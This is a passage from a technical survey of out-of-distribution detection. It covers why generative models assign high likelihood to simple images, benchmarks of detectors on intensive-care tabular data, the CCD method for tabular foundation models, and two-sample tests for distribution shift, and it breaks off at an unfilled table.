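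Most of InterNeg's advantage over NegLabel comes from adapting to the test images. On another collection of four OOD sets, its new way of choosing words lowered the average FPR95 only from 25.4% to 24.1%, and adding vectors from the test images then lowered it to 14.0%. The first few OOD images to arrive therefore benefit least, and an image's score can depend on which images came before it.

Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, found that detectors based on vision-language models withstand common image noise but are highly sensitive to how the user phrases the prompts. These detectors are also less suited to things that captions rarely describe, such as a new kind of flaw in a machine part.

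### Are imperfect detectors still useful?

Classifier-based detectors can still be useful, even though Li and colleagues show that they can fail badly. Many unfamiliar inputs in practice are closer to far-OOD than to near-OOD, such as selfies sent to a food classifier. With an FPR95 of 17%, a detector would reject 83 of 100 such inputs while rejecting 5% of normal ones. For near-OOD inputs, where the FPR95 is 65%, it would reject only 35 of 100. Even that may be worthwhile if a person simply reviews the rejected images and nobody assumes that all the accepted ones are familiar.

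A second reply is that a detector should mainly catch wrong answers, as Averly and Chao propose. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* likewise proposes judging a monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions. By that standard, the softmax baseline's sensitivity to uncertain labels is an advantage, since this is how it catches misclassified ID images. Yang and colleagues report in *ImageNet-OOD* that complex detectors once considered the best are about as good as the softmax baseline, or worse, at detecting failures, including those caused by covariate shift.

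This also weakens one of Li and colleagues' objections. They point out that a good classifier should give the same answer for a sharp and a slightly blurred photo of a dog, which makes its outputs a poor signal of covariate shift. But a user who only wants to avoid errors has no reason to reject the blurred photo if the answer is still right.

Krumpl and colleagues recommend the top-ranked detectors from established benchmarks for classifiers with a standard training recipe. For classifiers with newer recipes or strong regularisation, they recommend either using detectors that depend less on particular activation patterns, such as nearest neighbours, GRAM or the relative Mahalanobis score, or testing detectors on the classifier in question. Testing on the kind of images that users are likely to send is more informative than a high average over public datasets, because a detector that rejects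 textures and house numbers may still accept the fox.

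## Why can a density model miss out-of-distribution images?

Unlike a classifier, which learns only what separates its classes, a generative model learns the distribution of whole images and can produce new ones. Many of these models can also compute the density they assign to an image, usually called its likelihood. Low likelihood seems an obvious sign that an image is OOD.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this test can fail badly. They trained a generative model called Glow on one image set and computed the likelihood of images from another. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

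| Training data | New images of the same kind | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.07 bits per value makes a typical house-number image about 2^3,300 times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 image. Two other types of generative model had the same problem, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not help. Reversing the score would not work either, because a model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood.

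### Simple images get high likelihood

Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, but their pixel values vary less. Using an approximation for a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that lower variance should raise the likelihood. The likelihood did rise when they made CIFAR-10 images greyer.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, offer a broader explanation, that these models tend to assign higher likelihoods to simpler images. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of 12 image sets, and random noise had the lowest. When they simplified noise images by averaging larger and larger blocks of pixels, the likelihood rose steadily. Averaging also moves pixels closer to grey, which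 lowers their variance, so this experiment does not separate the effect of complexity from that of variance. Stronger evidence comes from the correlation between an image's likelihood and its compressed size, which was below −0.9 across the image sets for models trained on CIFAR-10. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports a similar effect in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

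### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain how this arises in normalizing flows, the family that includes Glow. A flow uses an invertible function f to turn an image x into a vector that should follow a standard bell curve with density p_Z. The likelihood is then

ln p(x) = ln p_Z(f(x)) + ln |det ∂f/∂x|

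The last term measures how much f stretches the space around x. In the layers that Kirichenko and colleagues studied, part of the image stays fixed and determines a shift t and a scale s for every other value. Each of those values becomes (value + t) × exp(s). Each s adds to the log-likelihood, but a large s pushes the result into the tails of the bell curve unless t nearly cancels the original value. Accurate pixel predictions therefore allow a higher log-likelihood. If the flow's prediction is off by 0.1, it can multiply the error by 10 before the result reaches 1. With an error of 0.01, it can multiply by 100, which adds another 2.3 to the log-likelihood for that pixel.

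Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, whether the picture shows a frog or a house number. A flow trained only on clothing could therefore predict the pixels of handwritten digits well. Simple images also get high likelihoods because their pixels are the easiest to predict.

Flows can tell the datasets apart, but ordinary training doesn't lead to that solution. When Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained flows to give one dataset high likelihood and another low likelihood, the flows did so. Detection also improved when they restricted the networks that compute the shift and scale, or trained the flow on features from an image classifier instead of pixels.

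### Where samples lie in high dimensions

Even a perfect density model can give its highest density to points that it almost never produces. In a standard bell curve in 1,000 dimensions, each squared coordinate averages 1, so a sample's squared distance from the centre is about 1,000 and its distance is about 31.6. About 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the centre. The density at the centre is about 10^217 times the density at a distance of 31.6, but the region near the centre has so little volume that samples almost never fall there.

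The typical set consists of points whose negative log-density is close to its average, the entropy. In this example, the negative log-density has a standard deviation of 22.4 across samples, and its value at the centre is 500 below average. The centre is therefore far outside the typical set, even though it has the highest density. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) suggests that house numbers are in a similar position relative to CIFAR-10, and proposes checking whether an input lies in the model's typical set. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the mismatch between typical and high-density regions.

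Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time. A typical sequence of 100 flips has about 75 heads, so a sequence of 100 heads is atypical, but it is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Removing one 75-head sequence from the typical set and adding the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. The typical set's small size and high probability are therefore not enough to justify rejecting the all-heads sequence.

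Li and colleagues add that typicality depends on which property one measures. In the 1,000-dimensional example, a point whose coordinates are all 1 has a typical distance from the centre, but its average coordinate is 31.6 standard deviations from the usual average of 0.

### How small an error is enough

Zhang and colleagues argue instead that the model assigns house numbers high likelihood because of estimation error. They consider it reasonable to assume that the true CIFAR-10 distribution never produces a house number. Its density there would then be zero, and a perfect model would detect every house number.

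A density model can generate convincing images and still fail as a detector, because a tiny error in its probabilities can be enough. Suppose there are a million equally likely ID images and 100 OOD images. If the model wrongly spreads slightly more than 0.01% of the total probability evenly over the OOD images, each of them becomes more likely than any ID image. Yet the average log-likelihood of ID images falls by only about 0.0001, and only about one in 10,000 generated images is OOD.

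Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, doubt that the supports are separate, since adding even slight Gaussian noise to either dataset would make them overlap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is untestable. Estimation error plausibly explains missed house-number images, but it cannot fully explain missed OOD images that the training distribution could also produce.

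### Density depends on the coordinates

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for detecting OOD images is the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), where p(x) is the density of in-distribution images. Even a perfect model of p(x) gives only the denominator of this ratio.

Density also depends on how the data are recorded. If z = f(x) is another way to record a number x, the density of z is the density of x divided by |f′(x)|. For example, suppose x is the brightness of a pixel, from 0 to 1, and someone records z = x² instead. The ID density of x is 0.375 + 1.25x, and the OOD density of x is 1 everywhere.

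| | Dark pixel (x = 0.1) | Bright pixel (x = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| ID density of x | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| ID density of x² | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| OOD density of x | 1 | 1 |
| OOD density of x² | 5 | 0.56 |
| OOD density / ID density, for x or x² | 2 | 0.67 |

A low-density test ranks the dark pixel as more unusual than the bright one when brightness is recorded as x, but the order reverses when it is recorded as x². The ratio of two densities at the same pixel value is the same either way, because squaring changes both densities by the same factor.

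Le Lan and Dinh argue that, given unlimited data, whether something is an anomaly should not depend on the choice of coordinates. They prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of densities. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. The results of typicality tests also depend on the choice of coordinates.

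The result rules out a general guarantee that low density means "anomaly", and using the ratio requires an explicit guess about what the anomalies look like. However, these transformations can be contrived, and people don't normally choose pixel coordinates to mislead a detector. Zhang and colleagues also note that a point outside the support stays outside it in any coordinates.

### A worse model can detect better

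Li and colleagues give an example in which ID data come from N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD data come from N(2, 1). The ratio of OOD to ID density is exp(2x − 2), so the best detector flags large values of x. A detector based on a perfect model of the ID density instead flags values far from 0 in either direction, so it gives −2 and 2 the same score.

Now suppose the model is N(μ, 1), where the mean μ may be wrong. The table shows how much average log-likelihood the model loses on ID data, and its AUROC when lower density counts as more unusual.

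| Model mean μ | Loss in log-likelihood | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect) | 0 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| −3 | 4.5 | 0.921 |

Moving the model's mean away from the OOD data improves detection, even though the model then fits the ID data less well. The models with means of −1 and 1 fit the ID data equally badly, but the one with mean −1 detects OOD data well, while the one with mean 1 does no better than chance. If the OOD data came from N(−2, 1) instead, their results would be reversed.

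Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with images. They treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution, so they knew the true density exactly, and trained a second Glow on 40,000 images generated by the first. The second model fitted these images less well than the first but was better at detecting photographs of celebrities, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96.

Li and colleagues then tested three kinds of generative model:

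- **Gaussian mixtures.** They fitted one bell curve per ImageNet class to a ResNet-50's features, as the Mahalanobis detector does. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, the fit got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.
- **Normalizing flows.** They trained flows of different sizes on celebrity photographs and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The worst-fitting flows detected poorly, but beyond a certain point, better fit went with lower AUROC.
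- **A diffusion transformer.** This model, trained on ImageNet, failed badly on Textures but did reasonably well on iNaturalist. The score was its diffusion loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. The model could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately despite never having trained on them.

The results show that better likelihood on ID data is not a reliable way to choose a detector, although the worst flows show that a bad model is not generally preferable either. One reason is that likelihood also reflects distinctions irrelevant to the task. Suppose a dataset has equally many dogs and cats, divided evenly among 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. A model that captures the frequency of each breed gives each dog breed one-hundredth the probability of each cat breed, but this difference does not help it detect airplanes.

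### Comparing with a background model

Likelihood-ratio detectors replace the unknown p(x | OOD) with a background model. Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary lossless image compressor for this. Their anomaly score is −log₂ p(x) − L(x), where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per value. Suppose a generative model uses 3.5 bits per value for a CIFAR-10 image and 2.4 for a house number, while the compressor uses 4.5 and 2.6. The scores are −1.0 and −0.2, so the house number now has the higher anomaly score.

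The table shows the AUROC of two models trained on CIFAR-10, before and after this correction.

| Test images | Glow | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++ | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| New CIFAR-10 images (ID) | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

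The correction solves the original puzzle but helps much less with near-OOD images. Some of the apparent success on near-OOD images may also be misleading, because Serrà and colleagues compared each test set with the training images, and the corrected Glow tended to give even new CIFAR-10 images higher scores than the training images (AUROC 0.618). The method assumes that the compressor handles OOD images relatively better than the generative model does, which is more plausible for digits than for unfamiliar animals.

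Other background models rely on different assumptions. Ren and colleagues (2019) proposed training one on randomly altered training images. This assumes that the altered images preserve the background but not the content that distinguishes ID from OOD images, and that both models capture the background equally well. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), Choi, Yoon and colleagues found that detectors trained on such altered images fail on some OOD datasets. Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020) instead trained the background model on a large, general image collection, which makes sense if the OOD images resemble that collection.

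### Testing for typicality

A typicality test flags images whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low, which assumes that OOD images differ in likelihood from ID images. Zhang and colleagues think that such tests succeed because they compensate for the model's errors, even if the typical set has no special importance. The 2019 typicality paper reports that results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

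The test works better on groups than on single images, because averaging reduces random variation. In the 1,000-dimensional example, a shift of 10 in the negative log-density is less than half a standard deviation for one point, but 4.5 standard deviations for the average of 100 points.

*Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning* applies this idea to single images by grouping each one with its nearest neighbours among the other test images. It measures typicality by distances between a network's features instead of by likelihood. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and house numbers as OOD, this method raised the AUROC from 0.828 for ordinary nearest neighbours to 0.898. With Caltech256 as the training data, both methods were close to chance (0.518 against 0.535). The method works best if similar OOD images arrive together, since an isolated one may have mostly ID neighbours.

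### Removing noise at several levels

A diffusion model provides more information than a single likelihood. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) describes DISC, a detector that adds different amounts of noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it each time. DISC compares the noisy and denoised versions using pixel errors, structural and perceptual similarity, and texture and frequency statistics. It combines the results into one vector per image, and an isolation forest trained on the vectors of in-distribution images gives the anomaly score.

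With ImageNet as the training data, DISC averaged an AUROC of 0.740, compared with 0.640 for the Mahalanobis detector. With CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis was slightly ahead (0.842 against 0.826), though DISC beat a diffusion detector that used only reconstruction error (0.753). The CIFAR-10 tests included mirrored and partly blacked-out images as well as digits and butterflies, so the CIFAR-10 averages measure detection of both altered images and new classes.

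DISC can also help identify the kind of shift. A small network trained on labelled examples from five OOD sets used with ImageNet identified the correct set 62% of the time from DISC's vectors, compared with 34% from the combined scores of ten other detectors. Training this network requires examples of each shift, which ordinary detection with DISC does not need. DISC still assumes that OOD images differ from ID images in at least one of the chosen measures, and Jaziri and colleagues recommend choosing measures that suit the shifts that matter in the application. DISC is also slower than most classifier-based detectors because it runs the diffusion model at many noise levels.

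## How well do detectors protect classifiers of tabular data?

Researchers designed most classifier-based detectors for images, and some do not work with the classifiers people usually use for tables. *DAGnosis* (2024) notes that OOD detectors mostly rely on neural networks, while tree-based models are prevalent for tables. A user can flag rows to which a random forest assigns a low maximum class probability, but the forest does not produce the feature vectors that methods such as ViM or SCALE need. Most of the evidence for tables therefore comes from neural networks.

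### Uncertainty estimates for hospital patients

In *Trust Issues* (2020), Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà trained classifiers to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital, based on the first 48 hours of data. They used records from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-III) and from hospitals across the United States (eICU). For each of 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pH, they computed six statistics over each of seven time windows, which produced 588 columns.

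They then left one group of patients at a time out of training, such as emergency admissions or people with epilepsy, and checked whether the classifiers were less certain about that group. The uncertainty estimates came from single networks, ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian networks. Newborns were the only group the models could identify. Two models that ignore the mortality labels, an autoencoder and a form of principal component analysis, also failed on the other groups.

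Many columns differed significantly between these groups and the remaining patients, but a statistically significant difference can be too small to show which group a patient belongs to. Suppose the mean of one column differs by 0.1 standard deviations. With 5,000 patients in each group, the difference is five standard errors, yet the column separates individual patients with an AUROC of only 0.53.

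### Another database and another age group

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, built a larger benchmark from 54,826 eICU patients and 18,180 patients in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. They compared 7 density-based models with 17 detectors attached to classifiers that predict mortality. The classifiers were an MLP (a plain feed-forward network), a ResNet (which adds batch normalisation and connections that skip layers) and an FT-Transformer (which uses attention to relate columns).

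In the far-OOD test, the OOD patients came from the other database, and the detectors used only columns that both databases contain. In the near-OOD tests, the researchers divided one database by a property such as age and trained on one part. The table gives AUROCs for some detectors. "Care unit" means that the training patients first went to cardiovascular intensive care and the OOD patients to other units.

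| Detector | eICU: other database | eICU: age | MIMIC-IV: other database | MIMIC-IV: care unit | MIMIC-IV: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.500 | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.568 |
| Normalizing flow | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.874 | 0.318 | 0.516 |
| LOF | 0.965 | 0.495 | 0.992 | 0.735 | 0.553 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 0.969 | 0.516 | 0.997 | 0.740 | 0.554 |
| Softmax baseline, MLP | 0.512 | 0.463 | 0.134 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
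| Softmax baseline, ResNet | 0.636 | 0.471 | 0.195 | 0.650 | 0.539 |
| Softmax baseline, FT-Transformer | 0.743 | 0.481 | 0.661 | 0.776 | 0.534 |

The best detectors separated the two databases almost perfectly, although the autoencoder, with an AUROC of 0.965, still had an FPR95 of 17.5%. No detector could reliably tell patients aged 70 or younger from the older patients in the training data, with AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.57 across both databases.

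Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) used the same eICU tests in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* and explain that the benchmark removes the column used for the split. The age test would be trivial if the data included each patient's age. Without it, a detector has to infer age from measurements such as blood pressure, which overlap heavily between age groups.

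One detector, tested by its developers, uses a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which applies a separate learned curve to each input value. Training changes a curve mainly near the values that occur in the training data, so the detector treats an input as suspicious if the curves give nearly the same outputs for it as they did before training. Its average AUROC was 0.941 with CIFAR-10 as the training data, but only 0.505 on the eICU age test.

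Azizmalayeri and colleagues suspect that the near-OOD patients overlap with the training patients. The autoencoder and LOF work directly on the columns, so their failure cannot come from a mortality classifier discarding relevant information. An oracle trained on both age groups, like the one Li and colleagues used for images, would show how much of the failure is unavoidable.

### One column multiplied by 1,000

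Overlap is a weaker excuse in the third test, which multiplies one column by 10, 100 or 1,000. The researchers repeated it with 100 choices of column for each factor. These are the AUROCs on eICU:

| Detector | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 0.844 | 0.894 | 0.905 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 0.744 | 0.889 | 0.913 |
| Mahalanobis, FT-Transformer | 0.599 | 0.795 | 0.875 |
| Softmax baseline, MLP | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |
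| Softmax baseline, ResNet | 0.494 | 0.351 | 0.168 |
| Softmax baseline, FT-Transformer | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |

The softmax baseline got worse with the MLP and the ResNet as the error grew, because these classifiers became more confident. Ulmer and Cinà's version of the ReLU theorem would suggest this result. Most of the uncertainty estimates in the 2020 study failed in the same way. A Bayesian network was one exception, but it predicted mortality with an AUROC of only about 0.62, compared with 0.84 or 0.85 for most of the others, so its uncertainty may only reflect a poor fit.

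Reversing the scores would not solve the problem. For the MLP trained on MIMIC-IV, reversing them would raise the softmax baseline's AUROC for the other database from 0.134 to 0.866, but lower its AUROC for care units from 0.660 to 0.340.

The FT-Transformer was less overconfident. Azizmalayeri and colleagues credit its attention mechanism, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention, and transformers usually also contain layer normalisation, which keeps logits bounded. In a two-dimensional example, the transformer's confidence fell in some directions away from the data and rose in others, so the architecture does not guarantee against overconfidence. The FT-Transformer also predicted mortality best, but the Mahalanobis distance worked better with the ResNet's features in the scaling test.

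Some methods from image classification help with extreme values. Clipping the features with ReAct raised the energy score's AUROC from 0.185 to 0.748 for the ResNet at a factor of 1,000. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) proposes correcting a detector's score based on how far the features exceed a threshold, such as their maximum on validation data.

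Even so, examining the columns directly often works better. At a factor of 10, Canevaro and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.646 using an FT-Transformer's features, while LOF reached 0.844 without a classifier. No detector in the benchmark exceeded 0.92 even at a factor of 1,000, possibly because multiplication leaves zeros unchanged. If a fifth of the altered rows were identical to the originals, a detector that caught all the others would have an AUROC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

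### Easy to detect but harmless

A detector protects a classifier only if it flags the rows on which the classifier does badly. In Ulmer and colleagues' study, the two databases hardly overlapped when plotted together, yet classifiers trained on one predicted mortality well in the other. By contrast, classifiers trained without emergency admissions predicted those patients' mortality with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.74, but the classifiers' uncertainty estimates barely distinguished these patients from the rest.

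Nguyen and colleagues found a similar mismatch with tabular foundation models. On a table of incomes, a shift in the data raised accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, but detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours still flagged almost every batch of shifted rows.

One cause, which *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* points out, is that detectors based only on the inputs treat an unusual value the same way whether or not its column matters for the prediction.

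### When a new customer looks like a new class

All the shifts in the medical benchmarks are covariate shifts, since every patient either dies in hospital or survives. Other tables can acquire new classes, and *CCD* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to detect these with tabular foundation models. In its example, an online marketplace sorts listings into product categories. The detector should accept a new seller's listing in a known category and reject a listing in an unknown category. The paper calls sellers, customers and other sources of repeated rows "entities".

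On a table about gestures, the foundation model TabPFN had a median confidence of 0.98 on known classes from familiar entities, 0.51 on known classes from new entities, and 0.76 on an unknown class. A confidence threshold that rejected most of the unknown class would therefore reject a larger share of the known-class rows from new entities.

Wu and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of how TabPFN uses its context. Each context row adds weight to its own class, with less weight the farther it is from the row being classified, and a fixed prior adds a little weight to every class. Suppose there are two classes and the prior adds 0.5 to each. If nearby rows add 20, all to one class, that class gets a probability of 20.5/21 = 98%. If the nearest rows are far away and add only 0.1, again all to that class, its probability is 0.6/1.1 = 55%, whether the row being classified comes from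 a new seller or a new class.

This differs from ReLU classifiers, which can grow more confident with distance. However, the model does not fit every table. On three, rows far from the context received higher confidence. On these three and the gesture table, the softmax baseline had AUROCs below 0.24 for the unknown class. Nearest-neighbour detectors reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.87 on three of the four, but distance-based detectors also tend to flag new entities.

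Random splits hide how much worse detectors do when in-distribution rows come from new entities, because they put rows from the same entity in both the context and the test set. On six tables, Wu and colleagues replaced the in-distribution test rows from familiar entities with rows from new ones. AUROC fell for all eight detectors. The smallest drop was 5.2 points, for isolation forest, and the largest was 15.8 points, for the Mahalanobis distance between TabPFN's internal features.

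### Calibrating on entities left out of the context

Their detector, Context-Calibrated Detection (CCD), creates artificial new entities from the data at hand:

1. It divides the context into up to five parts so that all rows of an entity stay together. It removes one part at a time and scores its rows with the rest as context. TabPFN needs no retraining for this.
2. It uses these scores as a reference for new entities of known classes. A distance that exceeds 99% of the distances for familiar entities might exceed only 70% of those in the reference. On the scale of a standard bell curve, this changes the score from 2.33 to 0.52.
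3. It combines three distances, measured in the original columns, in the directions that best separate the known classes, and in TabPFN's internal features. A distance gets less weight if it systematically ranks held-out entities as more or less unusual than familiar ones.
4. It adds the calibrated confidence score u to the combined distance v. The final score is (v + au)/(1 + a), where a is the share of held-out rows on which TabPFN's confidence stays above 0.9.

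Suppose a row has an unusual distance (v = 2), but TabPFN is confident about its class (u = −1). If confidence usually remains after an entity is removed (a = 0.8), the score is 0.67. If it rarely does (a = 0.2), the score is 1.5, because the high confidence counts for less.

To test CCD, Wu and colleagues built NEO-Tab, a benchmark of 14 tabular datasets in which all test rows come from new entities or later periods. The unknown class is usually the smallest class with at least 30 rows. The table compares CCD with some of the 16 other detectors.

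| Detector | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new entities | FPR95, new entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.676 | 0.566 | 68.1% |
| Nearest neighbours, original columns | 0.786 | 0.742 | 59.1% |
| Nearest neighbours, TabPFN's features | 0.838 | 0.675 | 64.2% |
| OutFormer | 0.748 | 0.682 | 72.3% |
| TabPFN-unsup, an outlier detector based on TabPFN | not given | 0.749 | 54.9% |
| CCD | 0.865 | 0.818 | 50.3% |

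CCD had the best average result on new entities, and its lead over nearest neighbours persisted with two other foundation models. However, its lead over TabPFN-unsup was not statistically significant. On its worst table, its AUROC was 0.488, about chance. When the second-smallest class was the unknown one, its average fell to 0.689.

CCD also needs a column that identifies the entities, and its reference is reliable only if future entities resemble those in the context. For example, if a marketplace that had only private sellers starts admitting large companies, leaving out some private sellers will not show what scores to expect for the companies' listings.

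### Which differences from images matter

Pixel values have fixed limits, but a wrong unit can multiply a value in a table by 1,000. The softmax baseline can do worse than chance at detecting such errors, while LOF on the raw columns catches most of them. Errors that multiply a value by only 10 are harder to detect, particularly in a column that already varies widely.

Tables also lack generic pretrained features like those DINOv2 supplies for images. A table's columns can hold anything from blood pH to prices, and pretraining on synthetic tables does not teach a model what those columns mean. In Wu and colleagues' tests, TabPFN's features worked better than the original columns for finding nearest neighbours when the entities were familiar, but worse when they were new.

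Repeated entities affect how a detector should be tested. A bank that will mostly score its existing customers can test on rows from those customers that were not used for training. If it expects many new customers, it should exclude all rows from some customers from the training data and check how many of those customers' ordinary transactions the detector rejects.

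## How is a shift in the whole input distribution detected?

Most of the detectors described so far score one input at a time, so they can miss a slight shift in the whole distribution. Suppose the cats at a veterinary clinic weigh 4.5 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kg, and the clinic's scale starts to read 200 g too high. Every reading rises by 0.2 standard deviations, but a reading of 4.7 kg is still ordinary. If the anomaly score is the weight, a random new reading exceeds a random old one 56% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.56.

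A batch of readings makes the fault obvious. The average of 1,000 readings has a standard error of 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032 kg, so a rise of 0.2 kg is 6.3 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance. However, collecting the batch takes time. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), which compares monitoring software on aerial images, times batch tests only from when the batch is complete, so its results exclude the collection time.

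### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test checks for any difference between the distributions of a recent sample and a reference sample, usually held-out data from the training distribution. It can detect faults that a comparison of averages would miss, such as a scale that becomes erratic but is right on average. The test computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. A p-value below a chosen limit, often 5%, raises an alarm.

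The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one column at a time. For every possible value, it computes the share of each sample below that value, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. For the faulty scale, the largest gap is 0.08, at 4.6 kg, because 54% of the old readings and 46% of the new ones are below that weight. If the distribution hasn't changed, the gap between two samples of 1,000 readings exceeds 0.061 only 5% of the time, so the test usually detects a true gap of 0.08. With 100 readings in each sample, that threshold rises to 0.19, and the test usually misses the fault.

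A table with ten columns needs ten such tests. If the columns are independent and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the limit on the gap from 0.061 to 0.077 for ten columns and to 0.091 for 100, so a shift in one column is harder to detect in a wide table. Testing columns separately also misses changes in how the columns are related, such as shuffled weights in the height and weight table.

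Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the columns together, using a measure of similarity between rows such as exp(−‖x − x′‖²/4). The squared MMD is the average similarity between two reference rows, plus the average similarity between two new rows, minus twice the average similarity between a reference row and a new one. Suppose the reference rows are half (1, 1) and half (−1, −1), while the new rows are half (1, −1) and half (−1, 1). Each column has the same values in both samples, but the average similarity is 0.57 within either sample and 0.37 between them, so the squared MMD is 0.40. To test for a shift, the analyst pools the rows and splits them at random many times. The p-value is the fraction of splits whose MMD is at least as large as the original.

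With a suitable similarity measure, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that in practice the result also depends on how one represents the data. For the same images, raw pixels and a network's features can produce different results.

A third option is to train a classifier to tell reference inputs from new ones. The analyst trains it on half of each sample and measures its accuracy on the other half. Accuracy significantly above 50% means that the distributions differ. For the faulty scale, the best rule is to call every reading above 4.6 kg "new", which is right 54% of the time. If each sample has 1,000 readings, the two held-out halves total 1,000, and 54% is 2.5 standard errors above chance. Comparing the two sample means would give 4.5 standard errors, partly because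 no readings are used for training. The classifier is more useful for images, where nobody knows in advance which property to compare, and the analyst can inspect the inputs it scores as most likely to be new.

*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its accuracy. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input an 80% probability of being new, the estimated density of new data at that input is four times that of reference data. This density ratio is the one in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, estimated here from examples of the shifted data.

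### Label shift and the classifier's own outputs

The deployed classifier's predictions can also reveal a shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a classifier that detects pneumonia in X-rays. It is trained in August and flags about 0.1% of patients over the following months, but in January it flags 5%. Because the classifier has not changed, the increase must come from a change in the X-rays.

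An epidemic could change the input distribution through label shift, in which the frequency of each class, P(Y), changes but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X | Y), does not. The classifier's error rates within each class then stay the same, so the disease's new frequency can be estimated from the classifier's outputs. Suppose the classifier flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 0.04% of those without it. If q is the share of patients with pneumonia, the classifier flags a share of 0.6q + 0.0004(1 − q) of all patients. If that share is 5%, q is about 8.3%.

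Lipton and colleagues prove that, under label shift, the distribution of predicted labels changes if and only if the distribution of true labels does. This holds when the training data include every class and the table of the classifier's error rates is invertible. With two classes, the second condition means only that the classifier flags sick and healthy patients at different rates. But label shift is not the only possible cause of a change in the predictions. A new X-ray machine that makes healthy lungs look cloudy could also raise the flagged share to 5%, and then the estimate of 8.3% would be wrong.

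A test on outputs can also detect other kinds of shift if they affect the outputs. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) combines a KS test on the classifier's scores with an MMD test on its features, whose distribution can change even if the distribution of scores does not.

### Failing Loudly

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared these tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They added noise, rotated and shifted images, removed examples of one class, and altered images to fool a classifier. Most of these changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images. The table shows how often each test detected a shift at the 5% significance level, averaged over all the shifts.

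| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
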